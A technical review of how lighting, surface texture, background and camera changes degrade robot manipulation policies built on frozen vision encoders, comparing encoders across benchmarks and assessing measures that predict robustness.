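The reflectance $\rho_c$ is the fraction of incoming light that the surface reflects. $A_c$ is the ambient light, which arrives from all sides, and $D_c$ is the light from a lamp, which a matt surface scatters diffusely. The vector $\mathbf{n}$ points straight out of the surface and $\mathbf{l}$ points towards the lamp, so their dot product is 1 where the surface faces the lamp and 0 where the light only grazes it. $V$ is 1 where the lamp's light reaches the surface and 0 in shadow. $S_c$ is the specular highlight, the glint on a glossy surface, and also depends on the camera's position.

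The camera records only $I_c$, so a white cup in dim light and a grey cup in bright light can produce identical pixels. For example, a surface of reflectance 0.8 in half light gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and one of reflectance 0.4 in full light gives 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4.

The surroundings often show whether the light or the surface has changed. If the light halves everywhere, the table darkens along with the cup, and the ratio of their brightness stays the same. A shadow that falls on only one of them changes that ratio. Suppose the white cup, of reflectance 0.8, stands in half light while the table behind it, of reflectance 0.4, is in full light. Both then have a brightness of 0.4 in the image, and the cup's outline disappears where it borders the table.

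Coloured light causes the same problem in each channel. A green cube might reflect 10% of red light, 70% of green and 10% of blue, and a blue cube 10%, 10% and 70%. Under pure red light both cubes give (0.1, 0, 0), so no later processing can tell them apart by colour. A red cube on a white table also nearly vanishes, because both reflect most of the red light. *RoboLight* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an enclosure with eight programmable lamps and found that coloured cubes could become almost imperceptible under light of their own colour.

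### What colour augmentation covers

Colour augmentation randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation or hue of training images, including the crops used to train the DINO family. It covers some lighting changes much better than others.

| Change of light | Part of the formula | Effect on the image | Covered by colour augmentation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | $A$, $D$ and $S$ scaled together | All pixels scale alike until they turn black or saturate | Largely |
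| Colour | $A_c$, $D_c$ and $S_c$ scaled per channel | An overall tint; strong colours can empty a channel | Mild tints only |
| Direction | $\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{l}$ | Some faces of an object brighten and others darken | No |
| Shadows | $V$ | New edges, some of which move with the arm | No |
| Highlights | $S_c$ | Bright spots that hide the surface colour | No |

Colour augmentation applies one rule to every pixel, whereas the last three changes affect some pixels but not their neighbours. Web photographs contain plenty of shadows, but two crops of the same photograph show the same shadows, so the encoder never has to match a scene with a shadow to the same scene without one.

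Even the covered changes move the features. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, applied nine kinds of edit, including brightness and contrast, to ordinary photographs. For each photograph, they computed the radius of the smallest ball that encloses the feature vectors of all its edited versions, so a radius of zero would mean that the edits had no effect. The radii were too large for Liu and colleagues to call any of the six CLIP and DINOv2 encoders robust in general, though the features of CLIP's vision transformers moved less than those of its ResNets of similar size.

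In *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of different kinds of light on a real robot's policy. They trained a ResNet-18 and a small policy network on 200 demonstrations recorded in white light with one external camera. One version of the policy used only random cropping, and another added colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours in the demonstrations. A third also trained on relit demonstrations, which software made by estimating the shape and material of everything in the scene and rendering it under new light. The team then ran 20 attempts under each of several new lights.

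The results below are for fitting a square nut onto a peg. Each cell gives the percentage of attempts in which the arm reached the nut, then the percentage in which it completed the task.

| Light | Cropping only | Cropping and colour jitter | With relit demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 95 / 55 | 95 / 45 | 100 / 80 |
| From the side, strong shadows | 0 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 90 / 40 |
| Blue highlight on one region | 0 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 100 / 45 |
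| Red | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Green | 10 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 100 / 10 |
| Blue | 5 / 0 | 45 / 0 | 95 / 0 |

Under the original white light, the cropping-only policy completed 85% of attempts. It still worked when the light was dimmed, but not under any other change. With colour jitter, the arm reached the nut more often under side light and regional light, but the policy never completed the task under either.

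The relit version's extra demonstrations imitated the six lights used in the test, an advantage that a deployed robot would rarely have. The result shows that a policy can cope with shadows similar to those in its training data, but not that it would cope with any new shadow. The encoder was trained along with the policy, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about frozen encoders.

### The camera alters the light first

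The camera usually adjusts the image before the encoder receives it. Automatic exposure scales the brightness of the whole image, and automatic white balance rescales each colour channel. Of the changes in the table above, these adjustments can largely cancel a change in overall brightness and a mild tint, but not changes in light direction, shadows or highlights, which differ across the image.

Cameras can offset much of a drop in room light. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations and tested them on a low-cost arm at about 520 lux and then at 45 lux. In the dim room, images from the front camera were only 3% darker and images from the wrist camera were 19% darker. The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. The 95% interval for the change in success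 rate runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 19, so a moderate effect remains possible.

This result provides almost no evidence about whether the policies tolerate dark images, because they received hardly any. Matching the room's brightness also did not guarantee matching images. In normal light, at the same lux level as the recordings, the front camera's images were 47% more saturated than the training images.

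*RoboLight* uses calibrated exposure and white-balance values in its image pipeline, so a dimmer room should give a darker image. Jin and colleagues trained a Diffusion Policy (a policy that generates movements by removing noise step by step) from scratch to stack three cubes. It succeeded in 70% of attempts under the training light and 20% when they halved the light. This twofold drop in light reduced success far more than an elevenfold drop did in Cowling's room. The robots and tasks differ, but the camera settings probably explain part of the difference.

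### From a changed pixel to a missed grasp

The same experiment shows that the policy's aim gets worse when the lighting changes. Jin and colleagues measured the distance between a cube's true position and the position the policy aimed for when the gripper closed. For the red cube, the first to be stacked, the average error was 12 mm under the training light. It rose to 16 mm when they halved the blue part of the light, 25 mm when they halved all of it, and 27 mm when they halved only the light from the lamps on the right. In the most common failure, the gripper closed on nothing and the robot carried on stacking with an empty gripper.

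The policy completed the stack in 40% of attempts after the colour shift, 20% with halved intensity and 10% after the change in direction, compared with the original 70%. With 20 attempts per condition, the 10% and 20% results differ by only two successes. The drop from 70% to either figure is much harder to attribute to chance.

Localisation can also depend on the object's colour. Halving the blue light raised the error by 9 mm for the green cube, from 13 to 22 mm, but by only 4 mm for the red one. The training light in this task was purple, a mixture of red and blue. A green surface reflects little of either, so the green cube was probably dark even before the change.

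### Frozen encoders under a new lamp

Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, tested frozen encoders under changed light on a real two-armed robot with five-fingered hands. Their own encoder, CAIP, learns from what human hands do next in a video. Pretraining works as follows:

1. A vision transformer, starting from the weights of SigLIP 2, converts a first-person video frame into patch tokens. A text encoder does the same for a written instruction.
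2. The text tokens attend to the patch tokens, which condenses frame and instruction into one vector.
3. A second network converts the next 64 steps of hand movement, about two seconds, into another vector. Each step describes the position and orientation of 21 points on each hand, relative to the current pose.
4. A SigLIP-style loss, with movements in place of captions, matches each frame to the movement that followed it.

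The training data consist of 32,041 hours of human video and 88 hours of robot recordings. After training, Sharma and colleagues discard the movement network and keep the image and text encoders.

The researchers froze each encoder and trained a policy on 200 demonstrations per task, all in the standard lighting. The tasks were pulling a lamp chain, dispensing soap and folding a pair of shorts. One test condition added a bulb above and in front of the robot, which cast shadows across the workspace, and the other dimmed the standard lights. Each figure below is an average over the three tasks, with 12 attempts per task and partial credit for completing part of the soap or folding task.

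| Encoder | Original light (%) | Bulb added (%) | Lights dimmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 vision encoder | 36.1 | 22.2 | 24.3 |
| MVP | 52.1 | 5.6 | 17.4 |
| CAIP | 81.3 | 51.4 | 43.1 |

With the added bulb, MVP's average is equivalent to two full successes in 36 attempts. MVP fell most on the soap task, from 93.8% to 8.3%, while CAIP fell only from 100% to 93.8%. CAIP dropped much more on the lamp chain, from 75% to 25%, because that task leaves little room for error.

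Differences this large are unlikely to be due only to chance in the 12 attempts per task, but their cause is less clear. The policy received all of CAIP's patch tokens but only a single class token per image from MVP, because Sharma and colleagues chose whichever input gave each baseline its best policy. MVP's poor result may therefore come partly from reducing each image to one token. CAIP's advantage may also have already been present in the SigLIP 2 weights it started from, which Sharma and colleagues did not test under changed light.

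CAIP's own pretraining used only mild cropping, so colour augmentation probably does not explain what it gained there. One possible explanation is that the loss does not train the encoder to represent lighting, because the future movement of a hand does not depend on it. The experiment does not test this.

### Light and background in LIBERO-Plus

Simulation allows far more attempts than testing on a physical robot. In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues varied the colour and direction of the simulated light, the strength of highlights and the presence of shadows. In a separate test, they replaced the textures of walls, floors and tabletops.

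| Policy | Wrist camera | Original (%) | Changed light (%) | Changed background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | No | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| NORA | No | 87.9 | 31.0 | 50.5 |
| WorldVLA | No | 79.1 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, external view only | No | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| π0 | Yes | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | Yes | 85.5 | 73.0 | 67.7 |

Changing the light or background lowered the scores of policies with a wrist camera by 5 to 18 points. The cleanest comparison is again between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT. With changed light, the version with a wrist camera scored 18 points higher than the one without. With a changed background the two scored the same, so something other than the wrist camera must explain why both coped with new textures.

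Fei and colleagues ran their black-frame test to find out why changes in lighting did so little harm to some policies. Three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts when the external image was black, but their success rates fell to nearly zero when the wrist image was black too. Fei and colleagues conclude that changed lighting mainly disturbs the external view, while the wrist camera still supplies steady close-range information.

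The first half of that conclusion is weaker than the second. A new lamp also changes what the wrist camera sees, and in Cowling's dim room the wrist image darkened more than the front one. All the policies in Sharma and colleagues' test had two wrist cameras, yet the one with MVP features still collapsed. Memory may also have helped in the black-frame test. Fei and colleagues found that success dropped sharply when they moved the target objects, which suggests that the policies had partly memorised where to reach. If they reached from memory and then corrected using the wrist view, that would explain the result equally well.

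Results from other papers vary too widely to call lighting an easy or a hard perturbation in general. *RoboLab* (2026) reports 90–100% success on two basic simulated tasks under different shadows, colour temperatures and lamp intensities. The lamp intensities varied by a factor of 500, but the rendered pixels may have changed much less. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that light and background were its policy's two weakest categories on LIBERO-Plus, at 53.5% and 55.6%.

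### The table and the background

A new tablecloth changes $\rho$ over a large part of the image without changing the task or the light. Suppose a mug covers 9 of the 196 patches in a 224-pixel image and the table covers 118. If pooling averages the patch tokens, the table has about 13 times the weight of the mug, so a change in the table's features can move the pooled vector much further than moving the mug would. Self-attention also carries some of the change into the mug's patch tokens.

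Attention pooling can in principle ignore the table, but does not do so reliably. When Sharma and colleagues visualised which patches contribute most to SigLIP's pooled vector in images of manipulation, they often found a few patches in empty parts of the background. The table is harder to ignore when its pattern resembles something the encoder has learned to recognise, such as fruit printed on a cloth. Tsagkas and colleagues included vivid patterns of this kind in their set of 30 table textures, along with textures that look much like the training table.

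Frozen features may handle changes in surface texture less well than changes in lighting. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), training agents on frozen DINOv2 features removed much of their sensitivity to lighting and object appearance. For the best agent, which plans with a learned model of its surroundings, most of the remaining failures came from changed surfaces rather than clutter.

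A new background can also make a policy pick up the wrong object. On a dark table texture, the *Leap-VLA* policy grasped a bowl next to the plate instead of the target bowl. Subtler errors don't always show up in a success rate. *ForceBand* (2026) describes a policy that picks up, squeezes and puts down an object. With a new background, the policy still followed the correct path, but it could squeeze with a different force.

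### The robot's own surface

The robot also appears in most of the images, and its surface can change when someone fits new gripper pads or wraps a cable in coloured tape. A policy that estimates the distance between gripper and mug from the image has to recognise the gripper. Proprioception helps somewhat, because it gives the gripper's position regardless of how the gripper looks. Sharma and colleagues' policies did not receive proprioception, so they had to locate the hands from the images.

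Benchmarks rarely vary the surface of the robot itself. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026), a simulated benchmark, changes colour and texture separately for the manipulated object, the object that receives it, the table and the background. Neither it nor LIBERO-Plus changes the robot's surface.

### The manipulated object

A new texture on the target object can harm a policy by shifting the encoder's features, as a new tablecloth does, and by removing the cue that identifies the target. If a policy has learned to pick up "the red can", or simply whatever is red, it may not recognise a blue can of the same shape as the target. If the instruction mentions the colour, the task itself becomes ambiguous.

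Few tests isolate this factor, even in 2025 and 2026. LIBERO-Plus does not change the surfaces of the manipulated objects, and none of the four tests below compares several frozen encoders within the same policy.

In the most controlled test, a simulation called *FabricBench*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to flatten a T-shirt and a silk cloth, then gave the fabric 50 new appearances without changing its shape or physical properties. Each result comes from 50 attempts.

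| Policy | T-shirt, original (%) | T-shirt, new appearance (%) | Silk, original (%) | Silk, new appearance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82 | 76 | 86 | 64 |
| LingBot-VA | 86 | 84 | 86 | 86 |
| GR00T | 72 | 58 | 46 | 38 |
| Fast-WAM | 92 | 42 | 64 | 0 |
| ACT | 70 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Diffusion Policy | 78 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The robot has to handle the fabric in every attempt, so these losses come mainly from shifted features rather than confusion about the target. Two large pretrained policies, π0.5 and GR00T, lost 6 and 14 points on the T-shirt, compared with 42 and 28 for the smaller ACT and Diffusion Policy. But size does not guarantee robustness. LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM both predict future images along with actions, yet LingBot-VA hardly changed while Fast-WAM lost at least half its successes. On silk, Fast-WAM still flattened most of the cloth but never met the success criterion, so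 its success rate fell to zero while its score for partial progress fell only from 87 to 75 out of 100.

Where the robot has to choose among several objects, the losses vary much more. *GLaD* (2025) gives results by product for LIBERO-PRO, another perturbed version of LIBERO, in which the robot puts a grocery item into a basket. When the items' appearance changed, the success rate of the policy UniVLA fell from 92% to 8% on alphabet soup and from 98% to 74% on ketchup, but rose from 94% to 100% on cream cheese. Each figure comes from 50 attempts. An average over the products would hide these differences. The policy may have recognised the soup by its label and the cream cheese by its shape or position.

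Per-task results on the original COLOSSEUM benchmark also suggest that changes to the object affect the policy more than changes to its surroundings. In *ActiveVLA* (2026), a policy that put a basketball through a hoop succeeded every time with a new table texture or light colour, but only 86.5% of the time with a new texture on the ball.

The clearest evidence that such failures are visual comes from *TACT* (2025), which trained policies for a humanoid robot to handle a box with its arms and upper body. *TACT* trained the policies with a single box texture, then tested them with the box covered in yellow and red checks. The policies that used vision failed, including one that also used touch sensors, while a policy that used only touch succeeded as often as before.

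## Which encoders hold up, and what predicts it

A fair comparison of encoders needs many policies that differ only in the encoder and face the same visual changes. Burns and colleagues ran one in 2023 with 15 frozen encoders to learn which ones keep a policy working when the scene looks different, and whether any measurable property of the encoder predicts this without running a robot. Later studies support some of their findings and contradict others.

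### Fifteen encoders under new light, textures and clutter

The ten tasks came from two simulators. In FrankaKitchen, a robot arm opens a microwave, slides one cabinet door, pulls another open, turns a knob and switches on a light. In Meta-World, an arm fits a ring onto a peg, moves an object between two bins, pushes a button, opens a drawer and hammers in a nail. For each task, Burns and colleagues trained a two-layer policy network on ten demonstrations, using the demonstrations and training procedure that Nair and colleagues had used for R3M.

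They then changed the lighting, changed the textures of objects and surroundings, or added one, three or nine household objects as distractors. Testing 60 policies per encoder under ten altered conditions took 9,000 evaluations across all encoders. Each evaluation had ten rollouts, so each encoder's average covers 6,000 rollouts.

Nine of the encoders were trained on ImageNet photographs. Some were trained with the labels, and others with DINO, masked autoencoding or MoCo v3, a contrastive method that trains an encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph. The four encoders built for robots were R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP. The other two were CLIP and DINOv2. Ten of the 15 were vision transformers and five were ResNet-50s.

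R3M and VIP comfortably beat the standard encoders under training conditions but fell behind them when the scene changed. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels did better than R3M and MVP, and one trained with DINO beat R3M, VIP and MVP under every kind of change except distractors in Meta-World. The best robot-specific encoder ranked seventh of 15. The smaller version of MVP fell from 39.9% success to 6.6%.

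This was surprising because first-person video of people handling objects looks more like a robot's view than ImageNet does, and R3M and VIP had been trained on over three times as many images. R3M's lead under training conditions may partly reflect its developers' earlier use of FrankaKitchen and the same training procedure. That familiarity makes it harder to attribute R3M's losses under shift to an unfamiliar setup.

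Burns and colleagues did not test how encoders handle a moved camera. They used two camera angles, but trained a separate policy for each angle and tested it at that same angle. "Robust" in their results therefore means robust to changes in lighting, texture and clutter. The abstract of the version published in the proceedings of the 2024 Conference on Robot Learning reports the same 15 encoders and the same conclusions.

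### What a second comparison confirms

Tsagkas and colleagues compared 14 frozen encoders, seven ResNet-50s and seven vision transformers, on ten Meta-World tasks with altered lighting or table texture. They trained each policy with five seeds. They also tested a trainable pooling step, but only their results with ordinary pooling are comparable to the earlier study's.

R3M again did very well under training conditions, with close to 80% success against an average of 63.1%, but again did poorly under shift. VC-1, MAE and VIP were also fragile. The trainable pooling step tripled their success rate under shift, so with ordinary pooling they can't have succeeded in more than about a third of attempts.

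The two studies used different numbers of demonstrations and different policy networks, so their agreement on R3M makes that finding somewhat more credible, although both relied at least partly on Meta-World. Six of the seven most robust encoders in the first study were vision transformers, but Tsagkas and colleagues found that the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network made little difference.

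The two studies also had different results for supervised transformers, which did well in the first and were among the weaker encoders in the second. But they tested different networks. Burns and colleagues used a small transformer trained on 1.2 million photographs with help from a larger network, while Tsagkas and colleagues used a Base-size one trained on 14 million. The label "supervised ViT" covers too wide a range of networks for a ranking from one study to apply to another.

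### DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and geometry-trained encoders

Neither study's simulated comparison included the newest encoders. *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 frozen encoders on 12 kitchen tasks for a simulated humanoid (RoboCasa) and 12 tabletop tasks for two arms (RoboTwin). The cameras are mounted on the robot, and the policy receives every patch token instead of one pooled vector. Each score below is an average over 12 tasks, with 150 rollouts per task.

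| Encoder | Pretraining | Weights (millions) | RoboCasa (%) | RoboTwin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 3D geometry from several views | 1,000 | 35.4 | 50.0 |
| C-RADIOv4 | Imitating several other encoders | 631 | 34.8 | 45.2 |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | 86 | 32.3 | 49.4 |
| DINOv3 | Self-distillation | 86 | 31.2 | 30.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | Image-text pairs, plus other losses | 86 | 29.1 | 44.2 |
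| VC-1 | Reconstructing hidden pixels | 86 | 28.4 | 25.1 |
| MAE | Reconstructing hidden pixels | 86 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| SPA | 3D awareness | 86 | 16.5 | 12.3 |
| SigLIP | Image-text pairs | 86 | 13.7 | 28.4 |
| Supervised ViT | Naming the category | 86 | 13.7 | 18.6 |
| CLIP | Image-text pairs | 86 | 11.4 | 21.3 |

These are ordinary success rates. RoboTwin varies clutter, lighting and textures, but Liang and colleagues do not report separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes. A high score shows that a policy can work in varied scenes, which is related to robustness, but it doesn't measure how much the success rate would fall under new lighting.

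Encoder rankings on RoboTwin and RoboCasa agree only moderately (rank correlation 0.43). Three vision-language models led on RoboTwin with 51% to 54% but ranked between ninth and sixteenth on RoboCasa. Training on geometry did not guarantee a good result either. VGGT-Ω came first on RoboCasa, but SPA came last on RoboTwin. VGGT-Ω has about 12 times as many weights as DINOv2, which nearly matched it on RoboTwin.

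DINOv3 is newer than DINOv2 and scores higher on standard vision tests, but it did worse here, by 19 points on RoboTwin. When Liang and colleagues raised the number of patch tokens DINOv3 gives the policy from 196 per image to 400, above DINOv2's 256, its success rate rose by only 1 point on RoboCasa and 4 on RoboTwin. DINOv2 also stayed ahead in their three tasks on a physical robot.

*Patch Policy* (2026) supports this ordering. Of five frozen encoders, DINOv2 and WebSSL (a self-supervised encoder trained on web images) worked best, ahead of DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and the video encoder V-JEPA 2. Within each task, the order changed little across policy network designs. The two studies' results differ for SigLIP 2, which underperformed in every environment in *Patch Policy* but beat DINOv3 by 14 points on RoboTwin.

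How encoders rank seems to depend partly on the simulator. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine encoders in several simulators. ImageNet-trained encoders did well in Meta-World, where CLIP and DINOv2 did poorly. The two DINO generations did well in RoboCasa. R3M was very fragile in the earlier studies but did well in SimplerEnv, which imitates real robot scenes.

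Dong and colleagues suspect that Meta-World's cartoon-like images differ too much from the photographs used to train CLIP and DINOv2. This might also explain an odd result from 2023. Burns and colleagues, who had half of their tasks in Meta-World, found that DINOv2 did worse than the original DINO both before and after the scene changed.

None of the three 2026 comparisons tested the same policy before and after a change of light or texture. They show that DINOv2 is a good starting point for a policy that takes patch tokens as input, but they don't show whether DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 loses less performance when the scene changes.

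### Frozen encoders under a moved camera

Kaashyap, Anthony and colleagues (2026) tested camera shifts directly in *Less Decoder is More Encoder*. They trained policies on frozen features for three simulated tasks and moved the camera by up to 1 radian (57°). With DINOv3 or a ResNet, success collapsed beyond 0.2 radians (about 11°). Success fell more gradually with VGGT, an encoder trained to recover 3D geometry from several images, and with SNAP, the team's own encoder.

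SNAP combines frozen DINOv3 features from several views in a further transformer. During training, a second network takes the combined features and the pose of a new camera, and predicts the DINOv3 features of the view from that camera. It predicts each patch independently, so it can't infer a patch from its neighbors and has to get the scene's geometry, including where things are, from the encoder's output.

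SNAP outperformed the DINOv3 features it was built on, so the improvement must come from the added network and its training. Separating those two causes is harder. SNAP and VGGT combine several views before passing features to the policy, while DINOv3 encodes each image separately. Kaashyap and colleagues suggest that contrastive training on 2D images suppresses the differences between views that a policy needs. This explanation fits the results poorly, since DINOv3 learns by self-distillation and a standard ResNet by classification.

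Some evidence also suggests that geometry-trained features are not enough on their own. Nakura and colleagues cite VGGT-DP, a policy that degraded sharply under modest camera rotations despite its VGGT encoder. In their own study, which varied the training cameras, the encoder mattered less than how the policy handled the patch tokens. The choice of encoder may matter most when the training data contain only one viewpoint.

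### Objective, data, architecture and augmentation

Most encoders differ in several respects at once. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a small vision transformer with DINOv2 weights averaged 97.0% success on LIBERO, while a ResNet-34 with ImageNet weights averaged 74.5%. On one of the four groups of tasks, they scored 95.8% and 37.0%. The two networks are about the same size, but they differ in architecture, training objective and data. The paper notes that separating these causes would require a transformer trained on labels.

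A few pairs of encoders come closer to a controlled comparison. The first four rows below show Burns and colleagues' results for success under shift, and the last two show ordinary success rates from Liang and colleagues.

| Pair | Main difference | Other known differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO: transformer, ResNet-50 | Architecture | None listed | Transformer much better |
| Supervised: transformer, ResNet-50 | Architecture | The transformer also learned from a larger network | Transformer much better |
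| MoCo v3: transformer, ResNet-50 | Architecture | None listed | About equal |
| DINOv2, DINO | Data and objective | DINOv2 has smaller patches and learned from a larger network | DINOv2 worse |
| VC-1, MAE | Data | Separate training runs | VC-1 3 points higher on RoboCasa, 2 lower on RoboTwin |
| SigLIP 2, SigLIP | Objective | Separate training runs | SigLIP 2 about 15 points higher on both |

Transformers clearly won one architecture comparison, won another that had a confound, and tied in a third. Together with the small effect that Tsagkas and colleagues found, these results are weak evidence that transformers are more robust in general.

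The type of images used for pretraining seems to matter less than many researchers expected. VC-1 and MAE have the same training objective and size, but VC-1 was also trained on thousands of hours of first-person video. The differences between their scores are small, some favor VC-1 and others favor MAE, and each score comes from a single training seed.

The robot-specific encoders may have failed because of their weak augmentation rather than their data or objectives. R3M and VIP used only random crops in pretraining, and MVP used no augmentation, while DINO and MoCo v3 altered colours and blurred the images. This difference could affect the results because the tests changed lighting and textures.

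Burns and colleagues conclude that augmentation matters more than whether the training uses labels. They cite the good results of DINO, MoCo v3 and a transformer trained on Stylized ImageNet, which changes the textures in images but keeps the shapes of objects. However, no two encoders in their study differ only in augmentation, and two of their results count against the conclusion. A supervised transformer trained with only crops and flips beat R3M and MVP, and DINOv2 did worse than DINO even though their augmentations were nearly the same.

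The training objective has the largest effect in the table, though this effect was not measured under a shift. SigLIP matches whole images to captions, while SigLIP 2 adds losses that train individual patch tokens. The other encoders trained to produce one output per image, CLIP and the supervised transformer, also did badly in Liang and colleagues' study. But the policy in that study reads patch tokens, which puts such encoders at a disadvantage. A policy that reads only the class token could rank them differently, so the ranking depends on both the encoder and how the policy reads its output.

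### Predicting robustness from the encoder alone

Training 60 policies for every new encoder is a lot of work, and a quick measurement that ranked encoders correctly would avoid most of it. In 2022, Hsu, Lum and colleagues analysed encoders' representations of manipulation data to find out what makes some encoders better for robots. Burns and colleagues looked specifically for a predictor of success under distribution shift, and their best one uses a vision transformer's attention map.

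In the last layer, the class token attends to some patches more than others. They average these attention weights over the attention heads, enlarge the result to the size of the image and turn it into a mask $A$. They then compare it with the labelled region $B$ of an object in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

If the mask covers 50 patches, the object covers 40 and they share 30, the index is 30 / (50 + 40 − 30) = 0.5. The calculation requires no robot images or further training, but it needs a class token, so it does not apply to ResNets. Burns and colleagues provide code for adding new models.

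Across the ten vision transformers, a higher Jaccard index went with higher shifted success. Three more familiar measures did worse:

- **ImageNet accuracy** is the share of photographs that a linear classifier names correctly from the frozen features. It predicted shifted success poorly among the seven transformers for which a trained classifier was available.
- **Shape bias** comes from pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. It is the number of answers that follow the shape, divided by the number that follow either shape or texture. It showed little relation to shifted success for the seven transformers. For ResNets it looked promising, but there were only three of them.
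- **Training-condition success** was related to shifted success, with large exceptions such as MVP. It also requires rollouts, though most laboratories run those anyway.

The Jaccard index plausibly predicts robustness because a class token that draws mainly on objects should change less when the tablecloth changes. If so, the index should be less predictive for a policy that reads every patch token, but Burns and colleagues did not test this.

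The transformers with the highest index still had the highest success in tests with more distractors. This was worth testing because distractors are also objects, so attention to objects could make clutter more harmful. The result doesn't show that these transformers lost the least success, because a policy that starts with higher success can lose more and still have the highest success.

### Attention to the robot and the object

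Tsagkas and colleagues measure attention on images from the robot's own demonstrations. Let $a_i$ be the share of attention on patch $i$, with all shares adding up to 1, and let $T$ be the set of patches that show the robot arm or the objects it handles. A separate segmentation model, SAM 2, finds these regions. The two measures are

$$\text{attention mass} = \sum_{i \in T} a_i , \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i .$$

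The entropy is low when attention is concentrated. Attention spread evenly over 196 patches has an entropy of 5.3, compared with 2.2 for nine patches. Entropy doesn't measure where attention falls, so an encoder that focuses on a few empty patches of wall would also score low. Attention mass measures location directly, but someone has to decide which objects matter for the task.

The correlation with success under shifted conditions was 0.81 for attention mass and −0.87 for entropy. These figures come from only seven vision transformers. Tsagkas and colleagues plotted each model with ordinary pooling and with their trainable pooling step, so each correlation is based on at most 14 points.

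For a correlation $r$ over $n$ independent points, $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, so the approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from $\tanh(z - 1.96/\sqrt{n-3})$ to $\tanh(z + 1.96/\sqrt{n-3})$.

| Measure | Correlation | Interval with 7 points | Interval with 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.81 | 0.15 to 0.97 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
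| Attention entropy | −0.87 | −0.34 to −0.98 | −0.63 to −0.96 |

The entropy result is based on seven points, so the true relation could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect. The shape-bias result among ResNets is based on only three, too few to calculate a confidence interval because the formula divides by zero.

The 14 points are not independent, because each encoder appears twice with the same weights. The trainable pooling step also raised success under shift and made attention more concentrated. The difference between the groups with and without this step would therefore produce a correlation even if neither measure could rank the encoders within either group.

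Liang and colleagues found a clear case of this with a different predictor. Its correlation with success was −0.80 across frozen and fine-tuned encoders combined, but only −0.40 among the fine-tuned ones. Most of the combined correlation reflected the difference between the two groups.

The Jaccard result has a similar problem, because several of the ten transformers share a training method and may not be independent. Three were trained with masked autoencoding, two with MoCo v3 and two with a version of DINO. If the sample correlation were 0.8, ten independent encoders would give a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.95. If the ten behaved like five independent ones, the interval would run from −0.28 to 0.99, which includes zero.

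### Do the predictors work elsewhere?

Burns and colleagues used the same encoders to choose the best of four measures and to report its success. A stronger test would fix the measure first and then apply it to other encoders or tasks. They also ran a small trial on a real robot, but both encoders in it came from the original set.

Dong and colleagues retested several of these ideas on their nine encoders. The table gives the correlation of each measure with ordinary success. Their segmentation score measures how well an encoder's features support segmentation in each simulator, so it is related but not identical to the Jaccard index of the attention map.

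| Simulator | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias | Segmentation | State prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.59 | −0.91 | −0.27 | 0.69 |
| RoboCasa | 0.24 | −0.29 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | −0.66 | 0.63 | −0.48 | 0.87 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | −0.25 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The first three measures change sign between simulators. With nine encoders, most of these values are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The clearest exception is shape bias in Meta-World, where encoders that relied more on shape did worse. Research on image classification would suggest the opposite.

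The last column shows Dong and colleagues' own predictor. They train linear layers to predict the simulator's state from the frozen features, including each object's position, orientation, size and material, the robot's joint angles and the type of lighting. They then rescale the accuracy for each item across encoders and average the results. This was the only measure with a consistently positive correlation, and it also predicted the ranking of five encoders on two real-robot tasks. However, the lowest correlation, 0.69 over nine encoders, has a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.93.

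State prediction is a questionable measure of robustness. An encoder scores higher if it preserves information about the lighting, but a policy might work better under new lighting without that information. Dong and colleagues did not test this, because they compared the score with success under unchanged conditions, not with the drop in success after a change.

Liang and colleagues went further and used all but one family of encoders to fit the relation between success and their main measure, inverse-dynamics error, then predicted the success of the family left out. Inverse-dynamics error is the error a small network makes when it infers the robot's commanded movement from the features of two images taken 16 steps apart.

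On RoboTwin, this reduced the average prediction error to 6.7 points, from 10.9 when guessing the mean. On RoboCasa, it reduced the error only from 7.0 to 6.7 points for policies trained on all tasks together, and not at all for policies trained on one task each. The five encoders with the lowest inverse-dynamics error on RoboTwin included one within half a point of the best, but on RoboCasa the same shortlist did worse than a random choice.

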